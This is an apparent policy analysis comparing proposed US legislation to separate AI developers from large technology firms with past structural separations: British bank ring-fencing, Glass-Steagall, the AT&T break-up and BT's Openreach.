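The Sanders bill would split Alphabet and put DeepMind on the AI side, together with Google's chips, its AI data centers and much of Google Cloud. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, would probably join them because of the bill's definition of robotics. YouTube and the Android phone system would go to the other side. DeepMind and the cloud division would still be in the same company, so their dispute over chips would remain internal.

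Search is harder to assign to one side, because Google puts Gemini's answers into its results and the bill treats distributing a large model as an AI business. On a strict reading, a search company that earned more than $200 million from those answers would become an AI company and have to give up everything else it did. The Treasury could write regulations to prevent this, and would probably have to. Google's search data centers might also pass the equipment test, and the search company would then have to rent them from the AI company. Alphabet would have a strong reason to argue for a small AI company, because its shareholders would lose half of everything placed in it.

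Amazon would lose its AI operations but keep its retail business and delivery network. The AI company would get the Nova models, the Trainium chips and the AI data centers, so the group Peter DeSantis runs would stay together. Amazon Web Services also hosts ordinary websites and databases, and the cloud division might have to be split as well, depending on whether that work counts as "related to" AI data centers.

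Jayapal's plan would separate Amazon's Nova models from its cloud business and Google's Gemini models from its data centers. It would also separate Nova from Amazon's retail business and Gemini from Google's search engine, because a chartered company could not be in retail or search. The plan does not define "AI company", so it is unclear what would happen to the infrastructure. If a company that owns only data centers counts as an AI company, Amazon would have to split into at least three companies: a retailer, a cloud provider and a model developer. If it does not count, Amazon could sell Nova and keep the rest.

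| Could one company own both? | Sanders bill | Jayapal framework |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Google's search engine | No, unless search counts as an AI business | No |
| Gemini and Google's AI data centers | Yes | No |
| Google's AI data centers and its search engine | No, unless search counts as an AI business | Depends on the definition of "AI company" |
| Nova and Amazon's shop | No | No |
| Nova and Amazon's AI data centers | Yes | No |
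| Amazon's AI data centers and its shop | No | Depends on the definition of "AI company" |
| Amazon's shop and a stake in Anthropic | No, if "held" covers minority stakes | No, if the ban on cross-shareholdings covers it |

The Sanders bill is designed to produce a company that owns data centers and frontier models and nothing else. The Jayapal framework would split that company in two, separating the data centers from the models. The difference matters most to labs such as Anthropic, which rent computers from companies with competing models and would continue to do so under the Sanders bill.

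### Safety, competition and wealth

Sanders argues mainly about wealth and control. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from his office, he calls AI the product of humanity's collective knowledge and wants the public to share in its earnings. He also wants the public to be able to "slow it down," and mentions threats to jobs, privacy and mental health. Under the bill, directors appointed by the commission could act on such concerns by voting to delay a model without fear of a lawsuit. But that power comes from the government's shares, so the government could use its votes in the same way if it held half of an undivided Alphabet. Separation would give the commission's directors a board that dealt only with AI, which might help them focus.

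The separation may even work against the aim of sharing wealth. The sponsor estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per person. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends. Because other shareholders would own the remaining half, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Separation would remove Google's search advertising from the businesses that could fund those dividends. Profitable chip and cloud businesses would remain, but the labs would add large computing bills.

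Jayapal puts more weight on safety, which she connects to market structure. Her article in The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), calls AI risks "driven by underlying market structures, surveillance business models, and profit motives." A press release from her office, Swenson (2026), *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, gives two more direct reasons for separating AI companies from big technology companies. Separation is meant to keep AI from being built into the internet platforms that everyone uses, and to stop companies from training it on data they gathered by tracking people online. The first reason concerns market power and the second privacy, though a faulty model might also do less harm if it were not included by default in a billion people's search results.

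Jayapal's article opens with a case that separation would not have changed. Sam, a 19-year-old student, asked ChatGPT about using drugs. By Jayapal's account, it gave him false and dangerous medical information and did not alert anyone when he reported trouble breathing. He died. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is already a standalone developer. A ban on taking part in search might force it to remove ChatGPT's web search feature, but it would still run the chatbot. Jayapal's rules on testing and on chatbots could apply to such a case.

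The press release also describes a "dangerous race to the bottom" among the companies that control AI. Separation might ease a parent's pressure on its lab, but the labs would still compete, and a newly independent lab without a parent's cash might face more pressure to sell. Most of the protection in Jayapal's plan comes from provisions other than separation. For instance, an independent chief safety officer could make it harder for a company to move its risk testers into its lobbying division, as Google did. Congress could require such an officer without breaking up Alphabet.

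### Objections and replies

Critics of the Sanders bill have focused on government ownership. The American Action Forum expects companies with federal directors to seek favours, such as rules that keep out new competitors or easier access to government contracts. It predicts that suppliers would worry less about having the best product than about having the best relationship with the White House. It also fears that other board members would change their votes to avoid retribution.

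Sanders answers, according to Roll Call, that the commissioners' decisions "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now." The bill partly supports this claim. It would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, bar commissioners from owning shares in AI companies, and limit any one party to four of the seven seats. But the president would choose all seven commissioners from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so the majority party in each chamber would draw up the names. Only one seat requires AI experience, and only one represents public safety or national security.

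The American Action Forum's second objection concerns common ownership. Antitrust law generally keeps one person from serving as a director of two competitors, yet the commission would have representatives at every large AI company, all pursuing the same goals. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competition between companies, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. Enforcing the ban could also hinder safety measures. If the commission wanted every lab to delay models with a particular dangerous ability until outside testers had finished, voting for the delay at all of them could look a lot like coordination, while voting for it at only one would give that lab's competitors an advantage.

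Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the plan would combine government control with incentives to make sure the companies never fail. The bill bans using the fund for bailouts, and Sanders's office adds that the companies would bear any losses. But the ban covers only the fund's money. Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and it would have more reason to if every household received a check that depended on AI dividends. Asked about AI companies that make no profit, Sanders acknowledged that some people have "doubts about the potential financial successes of these companies."

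The American Action Forum's objections do not cover section 4, although breaking up Alphabet in 90 days may be the bill's most disruptive effect. The largest AI companies named in the bill did not answer questions from the Columbia Gorge News about how it would affect them.

Jayapal's framework would require Congress to approve every AI company worth $1 billion. This would bring each lab's politics into the decision, and the companies most able to win a vote might not be the most careful. The missing definition is also a serious weakness, because it leaves open whether Amazon would become two companies or three. The press release argues that existing law is not enough because AI harms can spread too fast for enforcement after the fact, and fines neither repair the damage nor deter a company from repeating it. That is a reasonable argument for testing models before release, but not for barring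 a company that passes the tests from owning a data center.

Neither plan has advanced far in Congress. In August, BillTrack50's page on the Sanders bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), listed one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on June 18. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Roll Call judged passage unlikely under Republican control. At the end of November, Jayapal had still not introduced her framework as a bill. Both plans have a better chance of a hearing after Democrats retake Congress in January, but President Trump could veto whatever passed. Trump has spoken in favour of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed some kind of public wealth fund. But a government can take a stake in a company without breaking it up, so an agreement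 on sharing the wealth could easily leave separation out.

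## What has ring-fencing done for banks?

Governments have separated banks mainly to contain danger, and telephone companies mainly to protect competitors. When a large bank fails, millions of people can lose the use of their money overnight, so the state usually rescues the whole bank, including its trading losses. Britain ring-fenced its banks to shrink the part that would need rescuing. The United States imposed a stricter separation in 1933, but regulators began to loosen it in 1987 and Congress repealed it in 1999.

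### How the British fence works

The Independent Commission on Banking, led by the economist Sir John Vickers, recommended ring-fencing in 2011. Parliament legislated for it in 2013, and it took full effect on 1 January 2019, according to HM Treasury's latest review, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026). The rules originally covered banks with more than £25 billion of core deposits, roughly those of individuals and small businesses. In February 2025 the government raised the threshold to £35 billion and exempted retail banks that do little trading. Five groups now have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

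Each group must keep its core deposits, and the payment services and overdrafts that go with them, in a ring-fenced bank. According to EY's *Re-shaping the ring-fence*, a comparison of national regimes, that bank may not trade on its own account, make markets in securities or underwrite new issues of shares and bonds, and it may lend to other financial institutions only in limited cases. Mortgages, credit cards and ordinary company loans can go on either side of the fence. Barclays put its personal and small-business banking inside and its international and investment banking outside. Lloyds had little investment banking and kept nearly everything inside.

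The ring-fenced bank cannot own the investment bank, so the two are normally sister companies under one parent. The ring-fenced bank has its own board with an independent chair, and at least half of the other directors must be independent non-executives. It must also meet capital and liquidity requirements by itself, with enough shareholders' money to absorb losses and enough ready cash to survive a run.

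The ring-fenced bank must deal with the group's investment bank on arm's-length terms, and it may lend the rest of the group no more than about a quarter of its own capital. It also may not rely on the investment bank for staff or computer systems, although the group can set up a separate service company that works for both banks.

### A loss outside the fence

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of household and small-business loans and £100 billion of trading assets. It owes £94 billion to depositors and £94 billion to lenders in the financial markets. The remaining £12 billion is its capital, the shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses first. Then the trading assets lose £15 billion.

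| £ billion | Undivided bank | Ring-fenced bank | Investment bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and small-business loans | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Trading assets | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Owed to depositors | 94 | 94 | 0 |
| Owed to market lenders | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| Capital before the loss | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Capital after the loss | −3 | 6 | −9 |

The undivided bank now owes £3 billion more than it owns. Although its household loans are sound, its depositors have their money in a failed bank. Britain guarantees deposits up to £120,000 per person, but customers still need to receive wages and pay bills on Monday morning. In 2008 the government kept these payments going by buying large stakes in whole banks.

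With ring-fencing, only the investment bank fails. The parent loses the £6 billion it had invested there, and the market lenders lose the other £9 billion. The ring-fenced bank still has £100 billion of loans against £94 billion of deposits.

This works only if the ring-fenced bank has not lent its sister company too much. If it had lent £20 billion and got back 70%, it would have lost £6 billion, all of its capital. Under the limit, it could have lent only £1.5 billion, and would have stayed solvent even if it had lost all of it.

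Ring-fencing does not protect a bank from losses on the loans inside the fence, and it can make those losses harder to survive. If the mortgages lost £7 billion, the ring-fenced bank would be insolvent, while the undivided bank would still have £5 billion of capital. Northern Rock, the first British bank to collapse in the crisis, was a mortgage lender with no investment bank to fence off. It failed in 2007 because it could no longer raise enough funding from the markets.

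### What lenders charge a fenced bank

No British banking group with a ring-fenced bank has failed since 2019, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence that ring-fencing works. *The ring-fencing bonus* (Erten, Neamţu and Thanassoulis, 2026) examines what banks pay to borrow overnight in the repo market, where a bank sells government bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back, usually the next day, at a slightly higher price. The difference in price is the interest, and a lender with doubts about the bank will charge more.

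*The Ring-Fencing Bonus* (Thanassoulis, Erten and Neamtu, 2022), an earlier version of the study, uses confidential Bank of England records that cover nearly all such loans in sterling. It analyses about 2.4 million of them, involving 24 banks. The same pension fund or hedge fund often lends to several banks on one day, so the paper compares the rates that one lender charged fenced and unfenced groups on the same day. This removes the effects of market news and of the lender's own circumstances. The paper also allows for lasting differences between the banks and for how much security each loan had.

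Banking groups with a ring-fenced bank borrowed at rates 3.5% below the median. The ring-fenced banks paid about 10% less than the median, while borrowing costs for the investment banks in the same groups did not change materially. The last result matters because lenders could have charged the investment banks more if they believed the state would now let them fail.

These are percentages of an interest rate, and rates were very low for much of the period. The 2022 version put the group's discount at 0.85 basis points (0.0085 of a percentage point), or about £23 on an overnight loan of £100 million. The lender holds government bonds as security and gets its money back the next day, so it has little reason to charge for risk. The discount is good evidence that lenders see a difference, but it doesn't show how much safer the banks are.

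Lenders seem to have given the discount because the banks were safer, not because they expected the government to rescue anything inside the fence. When Thanassoulis and colleagues added measures of each bank's actual risk, such as how large a loss it could take before its capital ran out, those measures accounted for the discount. The discount also grew during the Covid-19 crisis.

Erten and colleagues attribute the discount to a one-way arrangement. The group can send cash to the ring-fenced bank in an emergency, but the ring-fenced bank has to keep enough cash to meet its own requirement, and the group cannot drain it to save its other businesses. They found that a bank could not get the same discount by setting up a retail subsidiary voluntarily, which suggests that lenders trusted the arrangement only when the law required it.

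The comparison has a weakness, because the fenced groups hold large amounts of British deposits and many of their rivals in this market do not. Households saved heavily during the pandemic, which could have made deposit-rich banks look safer with or without a fence. The researchers got similar results when they compared only banks of similar size, or only banks with substantial sterling deposits, so the extra savings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. One of the three researchers also worked at the Bank of England, whose regulatory arm enforces the fence.

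### Where the deposits went

Before the reform, a large bank could use household deposits to fund almost anything. HM Treasury cites research that deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than market borrowing between 2010 and 2019, a saving of £7 million a year on every £1 billion. After 2019, large banks had to keep this cheaper funding inside the ring fence.

Chavaz and Elliott (2026), in *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking*, studied how banks responded to the change in their funding. They compared banks that had to reorganize a lot with banks that had to reorganize little, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also capture everything else that affected British lending, including Brexit. They also compared individual loans by starting date and length, since a loan that ended before 2019 would not be affected by the change in funding.

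For assets allowed inside the fence, such as mortgages, the share funded by retail deposits rose by about 18 percentage points on average, according to a summary of the research republished by Finadium, a financial research firm. The large banks used the money to lend more to home buyers, and mortgages became cheaper. Outside the fence, they cut back on syndicated loans, which are large corporate loans that several banks make together. An earlier version of the research, *Separating Retail and Investment Banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2021), found that they also cut back on corporate credit lines and underwriting, and found no sign that they had lowered their standards for mortgages.

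Ring-fencing was meant to protect depositors at five or six big banking groups, but it also affected the smaller banks it did not cover. They lost mortgage customers to the large banks and moved into riskier mortgages that paid more interest. Chavaz and Elliott conclude that separation does not clearly make the banking system as a whole more stable. They also doubt that it reduces the importance or political influence of the largest banks, which gained a larger share of the mortgage market.

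### What the banks say it costs

The Vickers commission expected its proposals to cost British banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year before tax. That estimate included higher capital requirements as well as ring-fencing, and there is no agreed figure for ring-fencing alone. Some of the cost comes from duplication, because the ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group each need their own board, reports and many of their own staff.

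Several banks also told the Treasury that their ring-fenced arms held more cash than they needed and that their investment banks could put it to better use. They may well be right. But lenders trust a ring-fenced bank partly because the rest of the group cannot take its cash, so a rule that released the money would also remove some of the benefit of ring-fencing.

Ring-fencing also burdens some customers. A growing company that wants a complicated hedge against currency movements may have to move its account to the investment bank or to another bank altogether. Losing access to deposits hurt the investment banks less than they had feared, at least at first. According to *The unintended consequences of ring-fencing*, a Risk.net article, deposits fell by 45 percentage points as a share of funding in the banks' global arms, but the banks easily replaced them with market borrowing. Interest rates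 were unusually low then, and the same borrowing costs more today.

The threshold has also reduced choice for savers. Goldman Sachs closed its British savings brand, Marcus, to new customers in June 2020 to avoid having to ring-fence it as deposits approached £25 billion.

In April 2025 the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander's British business asked Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, to abolish ring-fencing. The head of Barclays, which has the largest investment bank of the five, did not join them. This counts somewhat against the view that ring-fencing mainly burdens investment banking. But Barclays may have stayed out because it had already paid to reorganize and abolition would also have helped its competitors.

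### Could resolution replace the fence?

Britain now has another way to deal with a failing bank, called resolution. The Bank of England takes charge of the bank, usually over a weekend, and makes shareholders and bondholders absorb the losses (bail-in). It then sells or reorganizes the bank while customers keep using their accounts. If resolution works for a whole banking group, it is less clear why the group also needs a ring-fence.

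Sir Keith Skeoch, a former head of the investment company Standard Life Aberdeen, led the independent review that the law required, which reported in March 2022. It found that ring-fencing had made the large retail banks more resilient and given supervisors a clearer view of them, and it recommended keeping ring-fencing for the time being. But it expected the benefits to shrink as resolution, the process for handling failing banks, improved. It suggested that the government could eventually exempt a bank once it had shown that the authorities could resolve it.

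The economists Alfred Duncan and Charles Nolan dispute that reasoning. Duncan and Nolan (2026), in *Structure and Resolution in Banking*, argue that resolution works better on a bank that is already in separable pieces. They express the expected damage from a bank failure as

S = S₀ − aφ − (1 − θ) · b · Ξ(φ) · Φ((R + γe) / Λ(φ))

S₀ is the damage if nobody has prepared. φ measures how cleanly the bank is separated, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the authorities' capacity to carry out a resolution, including the cash available to keep the bank open, and e is the bank's own preparation. θ is the probability that politicians lose their nerve and do not use resolution. The constants a, b and γ are positive.

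Separation helps even without resolution, because the government can guarantee the retail bank alone. The term aφ represents this benefit. The last term counts only if the authorities go ahead with resolution, which has probability 1 − θ. Ξ rises with separation, because a cleanly separated business is easier to sell. The cash needed to keep the bank running in the meantime, Λ, falls with separation. Φ converts capacity into avoided damage, with diminishing returns.

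If the authorities become more willing to use resolution, θ falls and the benefits of separation in the last term occur more often, which makes a stronger fence more valuable. The Skeoch panel assumed the opposite.

The argument is weaker for improvements in the authorities' capacity, R. The formula assumes that the authorities pay to keep the bank open each day until they can sell it, and that doubling their capacity halves the daily cost. Say a tangled bank costs 10 a day and takes ten days to sell, while a separated one costs 4 a day and takes three. Doubling capacity saves 50 at the tangled bank but only 6 at the separated one. Separation likewise saves less once capacity is high, so in this example capacity and separation are partly substitutes, as the panel thought. More cash for carrying out a resolution can therefore weaken the case for a fence, even though more willingness to use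 resolution strengthens it.

The model contains no data, but Duncan and Nolan also look at real failures. In March 2023 the Bank of England sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC's ring-fenced bank over a weekend, without using taxpayers' money. Credit Suisse lost about $69 billion in withdrawals that quarter and was too fragile for the Swiss authorities to risk a bail-in, so they arranged a takeover by UBS that same month. The British sale shows that resolution can work on a small, simple bank, but the Treasury still had to relax the ring-fencing rules temporarily so that HSBC could supply its new subsidiary with cash.

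Duncan and Nolan also use the example of TSB, a bank that was once part of Lloyds and still ran on its computer systems. When TSB moved its customers to a new system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts, and the problems lasted for weeks. Regulators later fined it £48 million. Duncan and Nolan use the case to show how poor control of shared services could cause a resolution to fail. It also shows that separating two businesses' computer systems can cause the disruption that separation is supposed to prevent.

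### The 2026 reforms

The government has decided to keep ring-fencing but loosen the rules. Its main proposal is a "New Growth Allowance", which would let ring-fenced banks do some business that is now forbidden. HM Treasury's July consultation, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), proposes an allowance of 10% of the ring-fenced bank's risk-weighted assets for credit risk, averaged over three years. Regulators weight assets by risk, so a safe mortgage counts for less than a risky company loan. A bank with £100 billion of these risk-weighted assets could use £10 billion for otherwise forbidden business. The Treasury thinks this could release up to £80 billion of finance across the five groups.

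The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, wants to delete the rules against sharing services between a ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes consultation paper on ring fenced bodies* (2026), the PRA's reason is that newer rules already require banks to keep essential services running through a failure. *PRA Proposes Deletion of Shared Services Rules*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, notes that separate restrictions on financial and commercial dealings within the group would remain.

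Some banks had asked the Treasury to go further and let the ring-fenced bank fund the investment bank without holding capital against the risk. The Treasury refused because this would make the two sides financially dependent on each other. The banks were also divided on the idea, and some feared it would damage depositors' confidence in the ring-fence. The two consultations closed in September and October 2026, and the Treasury plans to put its final rules before Parliament in 2027.

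Critics think the exceptions to ring-fencing are already too broad. The reforms would let ring-fenced banks lend to some financial firms whose activities resemble their own. Warwick Business School's *Ringing the changes*, an article based on the repo study, warns that such firms will also do things a ring-fenced bank is not allowed to do, which would make the bank's assets harder to judge. It asks why Britain would dismantle a system that "we know does" work in a crisis. That overstates the evidence, since ring-fencing survived the pandemic but has never been tested by the failure of an investment bank.

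### Glass-Steagall and the word "principally"

The American separation of 1933, known as Glass-Steagall, went further because it banned common ownership. It consisted of four sections of that year's Banking Act. Section 16 stopped banks from underwriting or dealing in most corporate securities, and section 21 stopped securities firms from taking deposits. Section 20 banned banks from having affiliates "engaged principally" in the securities business, and section 32 banned shared directors and managers. J.P. Morgan chose to remain a bank, and some of its partners and staff left in 1935 to found the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

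The Federal Reserve, the central bank, eventually undid section 20 by loosening its reading of the word "principally", although Congress had not changed the text. In 1987 it decided that an affiliate could underwrite some forbidden securities if they brought in no more than 5% of its revenue. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and to 25% from 1997. Banks had always been free to deal in government bonds, so they could move that business into the affiliate to increase its total revenue. An affiliate with $1 billion in revenue, mostly from government bonds, could earn $50 million from forbidden business under the 5% limit and $250 million under the 25% limit.

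The Federal Reserve at first placed firewalls around these affiliates, such as limits on shared staff and on lending by the bank, but it removed most of them in 1997. The next year Citicorp, a banking group, merged with Travelers, an insurance company that owned a large securities firm, to form Citigroup. The companies relied on a grace period that gave a new banking group at least two years to sell businesses the law did not allow it to keep. Congress repealed sections 20 and 32 in November 1999, before the period ran out, and Citigroup kept its securities firm.

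Sections 16 and 21 survived the repeal, so an American bank still cannot do most corporate underwriting itself, but a sister company can. Chavaz and Elliott therefore group the United States with Japan as countries close to ring-fencing. Federal law also limits what a bank may lend to its affiliates, but the Federal Reserve has relaxed those limits under pressure. In August 2007, as credit markets seized up, it let the banks inside Citigroup and Bank of America each provide up to $25 billion to their securities affiliates, far above the normal limit.

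Whether the loosening made banks more dangerous is still disputed. In a 2002 study summarized by Thanassoulis and colleagues, the economist Marcia Cornett and colleagues found that banks with the new affiliates performed better and did not become significantly riskier. Both sides can cite the 2008 crisis. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were investment banks of a kind Glass-Steagall had always allowed, so keeping the law would not have saved them. But Citigroup, which needed $45 billion of government capital, could not have existed in that form under the original rules.

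### Did investors trust a separate company more?

One argument for the 1933 law concerned conflicts of interest. A bank that had lent to a failing company could use its securities arm to sell the company's bonds to the public. The company could then repay the bank with the proceeds, which would shift the loss from the bank to the bondholders.

In a 1994 article, "Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?", the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan compared securities that commercial banks had underwritten before the act with similar ones underwritten by investment banks, which had no loans to protect. The commercial banks' securities performed better. Investors seem to have known about the possible conflict of interest between lending and underwriting, and banks responded by selling them safer securities.

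Their 1997 article, "Organization Structure and Credibility," compared banks that underwrote securities through an internal department with banks that used an affiliate with its own capital and board. The departments underwrote securities that looked safer, yet got lower prices for them than the affiliates did. Kroszner and Rajan concluded that investors discounted the departments' issues because lending and underwriting were too close together. Over the 1920s, banks increasingly chose affiliates, though no law required them to.

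The banks had chosen their own structures, so something else about those with affiliates, such as a better sales network, might explain part of the difference in price. A good price also does not prove that the conflict was gone. National City Bank, the forerunner of Citicorp, had the best-known affiliate, and Charles Mitchell led both. In 1927 the bank raised $50 million from its shareholders and passed half of it through the affiliate to take over the bank's bad loans to Cuban sugar producers. The shareholders did not learn where the money had gone until a Senate investigation in 1933.

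The two studies of trust seem to disagree about whether the law has to impose the boundary, but they looked at investors with different worries. Kroszner and Rajan found that a voluntary affiliate earned better prices, while Erten and colleagues found that a voluntary subsidiary earned no discount. Bond buyers in the 1920s wanted assurance that the underwriter was not trying to rescue the bank's own loans, and a separate board and separate capital gave them at least some. Lenders to a British retail bank want to know that the group will not take the bank's cash in a crisis, but a group that drew up its own boundary could abandon it then.

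## What has separation done in telephone and energy networks?

Telephone and electricity companies own networks that cost so much to duplicate that rivals usually have to rent them. An owner that also sells to the public can favour its own business by charging those rivals more, giving them worse service or delaying their access.

Suppose a telephone company charges rivals £20 a month for a line that costs £12 to run, and sells broadband to households for £25. Billing and customer service cost every seller another £7. A rival spends £27 to earn £25 and loses £2 on each customer, while the telephone company spends £19 and makes £6. Regulators call this a price squeeze. Making the company's own retail arm pay the same £20 does not end the squeeze, because the money stays within the group.

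Discrimination through poor quality or delay is harder to prove. When an engineer arrives late, it may be an accident, or it may be because the customer belongs to a rival. In electricity, a grid owner can tell a rival power station that the line is full, and the rival cannot check this from outside the control room. The owner can also decline to build a line that would bring in cheaper power from elsewhere. A rule requiring equal access to existing lines would not prevent this.

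### The Computer Inquiries

Data processing firms in the United States needed telephone lines to reach their customers, and the telephone companies wanted to compete with them. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, let the telephone companies enter the data processing business if they kept it separate from their communications business. Judge Tamm (1982), in an appeals court opinion, called this requirement "maximum separation".

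Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, recounts how the FCC first tried to draw the boundary by technology, with computers that ran the network on one side and computers that people used at the end of a line on the other. This stopped working once the same machine could do both jobs, so in its second inquiry, decided in 1980, the FCC classified services instead. A basic service carries a message unchanged, while an enhanced service stores it, alters it or lets the customer consult stored information, as voice mail does.

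AT&T, which then ran most of the country's telephone system, could sell enhanced services and telephone equipment for customers only through a fully separate subsidiary. The subsidiary needed its own officers, accounts, sales staff and computers. It could not own transmission lines, so it had to buy capacity on the same published terms as its rivals. The IT Law Wiki notes that the FCC exempted carriers without AT&T's broad market power and let companies apply for waivers.

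The separate-subsidiary rule helped delay voice mail. The cheapest place to store messages was inside the telephone exchange, but the exchange belonged to AT&T's network business and voice mail belonged to the subsidiary. AT&T asked for a waiver, which the FCC refused in 1981. In a 1997 Brookings paper, the economist Jerry Hausman estimated that voice messaging was worth about $1.27 billion a year to consumers by 1994 and that regulation had delayed it by roughly a decade. The AT&T break-up also contributed to the delay by keeping the local telephone companies out of information services until the late 1980s.

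In 1986 the FCC decided that the costs of requiring a separate subsidiary outweighed the benefits, and replaced the requirement with conduct rules. A telephone company could now offer enhanced services from within its network business if it gave rivals comparable connections, published technical changes in advance and kept accounts that exposed cross-subsidies. A federal appeals court threw out the change in 1990, and part of a revised version in 1994, because it was not convinced that the new safeguards would work. The companies continued to offer the services under interim permissions.

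Cannon concludes that the inquiries may not have "invented the Internet" but certainly contributed to its success. Much of the credit probably belongs to a rule that outlasted the subsidiary, which let anyone buy basic transmission on equal terms and build a service on it. The early internet providers that rented telephone lines in the 1990s relied on that rule more than on how the telephone companies organized themselves.

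### The break-up of AT&T

The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974 for using its local networks to hold back rivals such as the long-distance company MCI. The two sides settled in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones, and kept long distance, equipment manufacturing and Bell Laboratories.

The settlement removed the local companies' incentive to give MCI a worse connection than AT&T by leaving them with no long-distance business of their own. To keep that incentive from returning, the court barred the regional companies from long distance, manufacturing and information services. It also made them give every long-distance carrier an equal connection. Until then, customers of AT&T's rivals had often had to dial extra digits.

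AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984, the year of its break-up, to about 55% ten years later. Prices fell too, but less of that came from competition than it appears, because the FCC was also cutting the charges that long-distance carriers paid to local networks. The economists William and Lester Taylor argued in 1993 that those cuts accounted for the whole decline. The evidence on innovation is more favourable to separation. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American telecommunications patenting rose by about 19% after the break-up, mainly because of companies outside the old Bell system.

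The bans on entering other markets needed constant supervision. The regional companies kept asking the court for exceptions, and by the early 1990s a request could take years. In 1996 Congress replaced the settlement with a law that let the regional companies sell long-distance service once they had opened their own networks to competitors. They also began to merge. In 2005 one of the seven, SBC, bought what remained of AT&T and took its name, putting local and long-distance service back under one owner 21 years after the break-up.

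### Openreach's first separation

Britain started with a less strict form of separation. In 2005, an Ofcom review found that rivals using BT's network got inferior products, slow development and poor processes. BT avoided a referral to the competition authority by giving legally binding undertakings. It put its local network into Openreach, a functionally separate division, and agreed to "equivalence of inputs", under which rivals would get the same products as BT's own retail business, at the same price and through the same systems.

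This largely worked for existing products. Rivals could compete by installing equipment in BT's exchanges and renting only the wire to the customer's home. According to Ofcom's *Strengthening Openreach’s strategic and operational independence* (2016), the share of broadband connections that rivals supplied this way rose from 2% in 2005 to 40% a decade later. Part of that growth would have come anyway as more people bought broadband, but rivals could hardly have reached BT's scale with an inferior product.

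The weakness lay in decisions about what to build, because equivalence applies only once a product exists. Openreach's annual plan went to BT's chief executive and then to BT's board, whose directors had a legal duty to the whole group. If an investment would have made money for Openreach but helped Sky more than BT's own broadband business, the directors had a good reason to reject it. Openreach also depended on BT for much of its research and development. In January 2015 BT announced which technology it would use for ultrafast broadband, and how many homes it would reach, before formally consulting the other companies that would have to sell it. At the time, only 2% of British premises could get fibre all the way to the building.

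Functional separation did not end delays in BT's service to rivals. In March 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused its contracts to cut the compensation it owed rivals for installing high-speed business lines late. The misuse took place in 2013 and 2014, eight years into functional separation.

### The second separation

Ofcom wanted Openreach to become a subsidiary with its own board, and kept a full split as a fallback option. TalkTalk (2016), a rival broadband company, replied that only a full split would change BT's incentive. Cadman doubted that legal separation would give BT more reason to invest in fibre.

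BT's pension scheme largely determined how far Openreach could be separated from BT. The scheme had more than 300,000 members and a £7 billion deficit at its last valuation, and its trustees relied on BT's profits and assets to fill the gap. If BT lost its claim on Openreach's cash, the trustees could demand more money at once. Ofcom therefore rejected plans to ring-fence Openreach's cash or let it borrow for itself, which might have cost nearly as much as a full split. BT still sets Openreach's overall budget, and it kept legal title to the network when it agreed to the new arrangement in March 2017.

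Ofcom had looked abroad for models and found that a network's legal form was a poor guide to its independence. In Sweden, Telia had put its network into a subsidiary that still shared staff, systems and information with the parent. In Singapore, SingTel owned the whole trust that held its ducts and exchanges but did not control it, because a separate manager ran the trust under a board with an independent majority. Singapore's regulator nonetheless told SingTel to cut its stake below 25% by 2018.

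### What the monitoring has found

Ofcom set up a unit to monitor the new arrangement between BT and Openreach. The unit's first annual report, *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2019), found real progress but also more work to do. The next year, some companies still worried about undue influence from BT, according to Ofcom's *Openreach Monitoring Unit Annual Monitoring Report*. Ofcom (2023) attributed occasional breaches to staff changes and new computer systems. Ofcom's running record of the programme, *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017), shows that by September 2025 the arrangement was working well, with few breaches and no new formal investigations.

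BT and Openreach each have an office that counts breaches and reports them to Ofcom, so a low count depends partly on how hard those offices look. Ofcom is also judging a system it designed. But rivals have had good reason to complain and eight years to bring evidence, and Ofcom's recent reports show that it has not found enough in their complaints to open a formal case.

Full-fibre coverage rose from 24% of premises in May 2021 to 77% in July 2025, and the share of premises with a choice of networks rose from 30% to 74%, according to Ofcom's *Promoting competition and investment in fibre networks* (2026). At least part of this growth had causes other than legal separation. Investors put large sums into rival networks in those years, and Ofcom had made it easier for them to run cables through Openreach's ducts and along its poles. Ofcom had also set wholesale prices to reward building. Competition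 from the new networks gave Openreach a reason to build faster, regardless of who owned it.

Ofcom has had to keep regulating despite separation. In its 2026 review, it found that BT was still able to favour its own retail business and had an incentive to do so. It kept Openreach's duties to give rivals access, to answer requests for new products in a reasonable time, and to give reasons for refusals.

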